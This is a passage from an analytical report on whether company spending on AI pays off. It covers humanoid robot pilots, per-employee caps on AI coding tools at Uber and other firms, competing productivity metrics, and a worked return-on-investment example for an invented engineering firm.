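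The same article describes sewing robots made by Aitu that separate pieces of fabric successfully 97% of the time and are estimated to recover their cost in 18 months. That estimate is plausible only if failures are cheap to correct, because at 1,000 pieces an hour, someone would have to fix 30 failures every hour.

Both machines do one narrow job, and for such jobs a conventional robot is often the strongest competitor. Roland Berger notes that wheeled robots and camera-guided arms can already handle many of the simple tasks that companies give to humanoids. It expects humanoids to add more value once they can do several jobs without reprogramming, such as loading a machine on one shift and working in the warehouse on the next. A second job could also raise a robot's useful hours by reducing the time it spends waiting.

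### How few companies use physical AI widely

*Physical AI targets factory assembly pain points* (Chuang, 2026) reports Deloitte Taiwan's warning that only 3% of companies have broadly integrated physical AI into their operations, while 5% say it has driven transformation. If both figures come from the same group of companies, some of those reporting a transformation have not broadly integrated the technology, so "transformation" may not mean much. Deloitte blames slow adoption on compliance and safety problems. Low adoption is also consistent with the weak returns on humanoids, though it could equally mean that the companies with the most to gain have not started.

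Sales figures overstate how many humanoid robots do useful work. Alex Zhou, the founder of LinkerBot, estimates that customers installed about 20,000 worldwide in 2025 but that only a few thousand were doing work, according to Nexithon Technologies. Buyers wanted most of the rest for entertainment. Roland Berger forecasts a market worth trillions of dollars, but its *Humanoid robots* (2026) acknowledges that there are "only very few productive use cases" today.

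### When a pilot continues for its own sake

A robot pilot program can become spending for its own sake, much as a token leaderboard can. Total hours and total totes moved can only go up, so every month looks like progress. Nobody has published the figures that would show whether Digit pays for itself, such as totes per robot-hour, uptime and the share of tasks that need a person's help.

A company can have a good reason to run a pilot at a loss. Factories often lose productivity when they first adopt AI, and staff need practice with a new machine. Roland Berger accepts that the simplest uses of humanoids often lack an ordinary business case and serve mainly to develop the technology. It advises robot makers to run trials of 10 to 50 robots that prioritize varied data over output.

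The data from such a trial mostly improves the maker's product, so the customer should get something in return. Roland Berger suggests a lower price or early access. A customer that pays full price, learns nothing it can use and extends the pilot anyway is spending money to look innovative.

Announcements of large orders are also poor evidence of demand. Roland Berger advises companies to sign non-binding letters of intent because these cost the customer little and help the robot maker raise money. In November 2026, GXO signed such a letter with Apptronik for up to 1,000 Apollo robots over four years.

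GXO's trials in working warehouses begin in 2027, and the larger rollout depends on meeting agreed targets for productivity, safety and operations, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026). The productivity target can show a return only if it measures completed work per dollar, including the cost of the time people spend supervising the robots.

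GXO also plans to install wheeled pallet robots, robotic arms and AI cameras at major US sites from early 2027. It should compare Apollo with these machines as well as with its workers, because a humanoid that costs less than a worker is still a poor purchase if a simpler machine can do the same job for less.

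## Setting a budget and deciding when to stop

Unlike a company that rents a robot, one that pays for tokens often can't estimate next year's bill, because the bill depends on what thousands of employees ask agents to do. In 2026, many companies set spending limits only after receiving an unexpectedly high invoice.

### Uber's $1,500 cap

Uber ranked its teams by AI use before it used up its 2026 AI budget in four months, as Angelo (2026) reports in *Uber burned through its entire 2026 AI budget in four months*. The overspending is weak evidence of waste because, as Willison (2026) points out, Uber would have set the budget in 2025, before anyone could know how popular coding agents would become. It is more damaging that Uber's operating chief, Andrew Macdonald, admitted that the link between AI use and better features for customers was "not there yet."

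Uber responded by limiting employees to $1,500 a month for each AI coding tool, according to Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026). Employees can ask to exceed the limit, according to Lung's *Uber caps staff use of AI coding tools after blowing its budget* (2026). An engineer who used two tools up to the limit would cost $36,000 a year, which Willison puts at about 11% of the median pay of Uber's US engineers. The limit is high enough that it doesn't affect most ordinary use. Even at the company that ordered its engineers to double their output, spending averaged $856 per engineer in April.

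Uber's AI spending then stayed roughly level from April to August. Medisetty (2026) reports in *Running a Software Factory Efficiently at Uber Scale* that weekly agent requests grew 9.4-fold between February and August. That growth is measured from two months earlier than the spending, so it does not mean that requests became nine times cheaper. For a single model, the cost of 1,000 requests fell 34% from its peak. At constant spending, that pays for about 50% more requests, so the rest of the growth must have come before April or from cheaper models.

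Some savings require no sacrifice from employees. In one of Medisetty's tests, a database query that returned 50 rows used 1.4 million tokens when the agent read every response, but 900 tokens when a short program handled the responses and gave the agent a summary. Uber also gave each engineer one allowance across all interactive tools. It set alerts at 50%, 80% and 100% of expected spending and required a manager's approval for more.

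Nobody outside Uber can tell how the cap affected output. The Stack reports that Uber said coding output per engineer had doubled, but the finance chief, Balaji Krishnamurthy, warned that there was "a lot more nuance to this." Better models could have raised output despite the cap. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *After blowing through its entire 2026 AI budget in months* that the technology chief, Praveen Neppalli Naga, credited the lower unit costs to engineering and denied restricting access. A fair test would leave some teams without a cap and compare their finished work with that of capped teams.

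### Limits at other companies

*Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by June, AT&T had limited some employees' access to GitHub Copilot and Meta was curbing staff spending on AI tools. AT&T later cut the cost of coding and some other tasks by as much as 56% by sending them to cheaper models, according to PYMNTS's *AT&T Slashes AI Costs by Adopting Model Routers and Open Source* (2026). The figure doesn't show whether the work stayed as good. AT&T plans to hold its spending on Anthropic and OpenAI models flat in the coming years, according to The Information's *AT&T is Using Open Source Models to Curb Anthropic Bills*.

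Apple cut some engineers' daily allowance from $300 to $200 in October (Blake, 2026, *AI Spending Cuts Hit Apple and Big Tech Engineers*). Over 21 working days, $200 a day comes to $4,200 a month, nearly three times Uber's limit for one tool. Most companies spend far less. SemiAnalysis finds that many of the more technology-minded large US companies spend well under $2,000 per employee a year.

### What each kind of limit stops

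A cap per person is easy to run and makes the largest possible bill predictable. But it limits spending regardless of what the spending achieves. An engineer who spends $1,400 on pointless questions stays under Uber's cap. The Bun rewrite, which one engineer supervised, used about $165,000 in tokens at list prices, or about 110 times the cap. A company with a strict cap would never find out whether such a project works, so it needs a quick way to grant exceptions.

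Cohen (2026), in *Our AI agent experience*, opposes all rationing, arguing that a company can recover from overspending in the next quarter but can't recover from being left behind. That argument could justify any amount of spending. A company can also lose little by waiting, because the cost of a given level of capability falls about 13-fold a year. Cohen's argument is stronger for skills that employees can learn only through practice, though a modest allowance is enough for much of that practice.

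Cognition, the maker of Devin, plans to give its most efficient engineers larger token allowances, according to The Information's *Cognition’s Plan to Limit Tokenmaxxing to the Most Efficient Engineers*. The plan depends on measuring efficiency well. Tokens per commit would be a poor measure because it would reward engineers simply for making more commits.

Budgeting by project makes the person responsible for a result also responsible for its cost. According to a leaked memo, Accenture pays $29 a month per person for Claude from central funds, and any further spending needs authorization and is charged to a project. Waterschoot (2026) notes in *AI is getting the travel-policy treatment* that some staff had been spending as much as $1,000 a month, and that Accenture denies having set a firm limit. Project budgets make early trials hard to fund, because an untested idea doesn't yet have a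 project to pay for it. Microsoft instead gives each division a pool of tokens, according to Открытые системы's *Microsoft ограничивает использование ИИ-инструментов сотрудниками* (2026). A pool leaves room for early trials, but one heavy user can use it up.

Restricting expensive models is meant to reduce the cost of each task. Citi went furthest, switching off Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and GPT-5.5 for its employees in June after its vendor began charging by use. Nolan (2026) reports this in *Major Companies Throttle Employee AI Access as Costs Exceed Budgets*, citing internal documents obtained by 404 Media. A complete ban can raise total costs if employees have to finish work that the weaker model fails to do. Requiring approval is less drastic, but ten minutes of a manager's time at $94 an hour costs about $16. That is reasonable for a $500 job but too much for an 85-cent one, so managers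 should approve types of work rather than individual requests.

Under payment by result, the buyer pays only for work it accepts, such as a customer complaint that stays resolved for 30 days. The vendor bears the cost of failed attempts and will charge more for that risk. The vendor also has reason to choose easy cases and to argue about what counts as resolved. The buyer still pays for checking the work. Uber pays for tokens but uses a similar approach internally. For agents that work without an engineer guiding them, it tracks the cost per merged pull request, code review or alert, along with a sign of quality such as the share of changes it later reverts.

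A sensible combination for most companies is to give everyone a modest allowance, set project budgets for larger sums, and pay by result where both sides can define the result in a sentence.

### Agentic work units and other replacements

Salesforce, which sells AI agents for customer service and sales, proposes replacing token counts with "agentic work units," meant to measure completed work. Axios' *Salesforce takes on "tokenmaxxing"* reports that Singapore Airlines uses them to track how long agents take to resolve customers' problems. Salesforce designed the formula and decides what counts as a unit, with no outside audit, and it earns more when customers value its agents highly. The total of 2.4 billion units it has counted so far is little use to anyone judging a purchase, because the formula gives each customer a different measure.

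Buyers have made their own measures. Revenium, which tracks token spending, helps clients link that spending to results such as the number of software features shipped, according to DePillis. Elisity uses "bionic head count." It divides AI spending by the average cost of an employee, adds the result to the number of human staff, and divides revenue by the total.

| | Who defines it | How the figure can mislead | Link to income or cost |
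|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic work units | The vendor | An agent closes a case it has not solved | None unless the buyer adds one |
| Features shipped | The buyer | A team splits one feature into three | Weak until customers use the features |
| Cost per merged pull request | The buyer | Engineers split changes or avoid hard ones | Cost only |
| Bionic head count | The buyer | Revenue rises for another reason | Income, but not profit |

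Bionic head count is the hardest measure for an engineer to inflate, but spending that meets it can still lose money. Suppose a company has 100 employees who cost $150,000 each, and revenue of $20 million, or $200,000 per head. Spending $1.5 million on AI adds ten virtual employees, so revenue must reach $22 million to keep revenue per head at $200,000. If half of the extra $2 million goes on other costs, only $1 million is left to cover the $1.5 million of AI, and the company is $500,000 worse off with the same revenue per head.

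### A full assessment of an invented firm

A hypothetical firm has 200 engineers, who cost $15,000 a month each, and wants to know whether last month's AI spending paid off. AI Engineer recommends starting with a ledger of costs, then deciding which tasks to count and how long to follow them.

1. **Invoice.** The firm paid $120,000 for tokens, or $600 per engineer.
2. **Extra merged work.** Engineers merged 4,000 pull requests a month before they had AI and merge 5,600 now. Teams that adopted late had already grown by 15% without it, so the firm would probably have reached 4,600. AI added 1,000.
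3. **Extra accepted work.** The firm accepts a change if it is still in use 60 days after the merge. Of the 1,000, 900 pass.
4. **Value.** The firm would otherwise have paid engineers to make a third of these changes, at $750 each (a month's pay divided by 20 pull requests). It values the other 600 at $75 each. The total is $270,000.
5. **Hidden costs.** Review, rework and failed builds cost $75 for each added pull request, as in the earlier $120 estimate without its tokens. That makes $75,000. Running the tools and checking security costs another $15,000.

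The firm gains $270,000 − $120,000 − $90,000 = $60,000 a month, or 29 cents for every dollar of cost.

Step 5 counts reviewers' hours because reviewers at this firm took that time from customer support, which pull requests don't measure. If they had taken it from coding, the number of merged pull requests would already be lower, and including their hours would count the loss twice.

To find the marginal return, the firm had given half of its engineers, chosen at random, an allowance of $400 a month and the other half $800. Everyone used the full amount:

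| | $400 group | $800 group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | $40,000 | $80,000 | $40,000 |
| Added pull requests | 425 | 575 | 150 |
| Value of the 90% accepted | $114,750 | $155,250 | $40,500 |
| Review, rework and failed builds | $31,875 | $43,125 | $11,250 |

The second $40,000 bought work worth $40,500, but handling that work cost $11,250, so the firm lost $10,750, or about 27 cents per dollar of tokens. The firm should keep the program and give everyone the $400 allowance. The higher allowance would be profitable only if the additional accepted changes were worth more than about $380 each, instead of $300. The difference of 150 pull requests in one month could also be due to chance, so the firm should run the comparison for at least a quarter and measure each engineer against their own earlier average.

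The estimate for the whole program is uncertain too, mainly because of two inputs:

| | Low | High | Monthly result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests AI added | 600 | 1,400 | −$18,000 to +$138,000 |
| Average value of an accepted change | $200 | $400 | −$30,000 to +$150,000 |
| Both together | | | −$72,000 to +$264,000 |

The program probably pays, but a loss is possible, and a manager who reported only the $60,000 would hide that.

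The verdict depends on the firm's assumption that it would have paid engineers to make a third of the accepted changes. If the true share is a fifth, the value of the changes falls to $189,000 and the program loses $21,000 a month. It breaks even at about 23%. Product managers could check the share by reviewing a random sample of changes and marking the ones they would have hired someone to make. If they mark a third of a sample of 50, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points, so the program could still be losing money. With a sample of 200, the margin is about 6.5 points, which is small enough to rule out a loss if the firm's other assumptions hold.

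### Rules for an experiment

A test of marginal return would reject most experiments, since they usually produce nothing at first. Exploration therefore needs its own budget, and before each experiment starts the company should write down four things:

- **A fixed sum.** It covers people's time as well as tokens.
- **A question.** "Can an agent fix customers' bug reports without an engineer writing the code?" has an answer. "How can we use more AI?" doesn't.
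- **A date.** Eight weeks is long enough for many software trials, though a factory system may need two years.
- **A result that would end it.** For the bug reports, this might be fewer than 30 accepted fixes out of 100, or more than 15 minutes of checking for each.

A company that budgets only for tokens will start too many experiments, because it leaves out staff time. Suppose the invented firm sets aside $15,000 in tokens for the bug-report trial, and success would save it $10,000 a month for a year. If tokens were the only cost, the trial would be worth starting if its chance of success were above 12.5%. But an engineer working on it full time for eight weeks costs another $30,000, which raises the threshold to 37.5%.

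Someone who doesn't run the project should make the final decision. A clear "no" is still useful because it saves other teams from trying the same thing. The team should keep the 100 bug reports as a test set so it can run them again when a better model arrives. Uber does this with real pull requests that contain known bugs, which it uses to choose the model for its automated reviewer. With a saved test set, the team can stop the project while it waits for the next model, then check in an afternoon whether that model fixes the problem.

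An extension should require a new budget, a new end date and evidence that an early measure has improved. Without that evidence, the project should end even if the remaining cost looks small.

### Warning signs

None of these signs proves that a company is buying compute for its own sake. Each one has an innocent explanation, which the observation beside it would support:

| Warning sign | What would clear the project |
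|---|---|
| Reports list only tokens, sessions or agent hours | A result chosen in advance improved as use rose |
| Use jumps just before an allowance expires | People accept and use the late work as often as the rest |
| Agents keep retrying without finishing | The cost per accepted result, failures included, is still below its value |
| The bill grows but accepted results do not | The new tasks are harder, or each result now takes less of people's time |
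| The team postpones the deadline | A measure named at the start has improved since the last review |
| The team changes its measure of success | The old measure improved too, or the team recorded its fault before seeing the results |
| Nobody can name a user of the output | A two-week pause causes delays or complaints |

The pause is the most direct of these tests because it shows what happens without the AI. It works best when the company picks the paused teams at random and doesn't tell any manager to make up the difference. It is a poor test of projects whose benefits arrive slowly, such as predictive maintenance. For those, the company has to rely on early measures instead.
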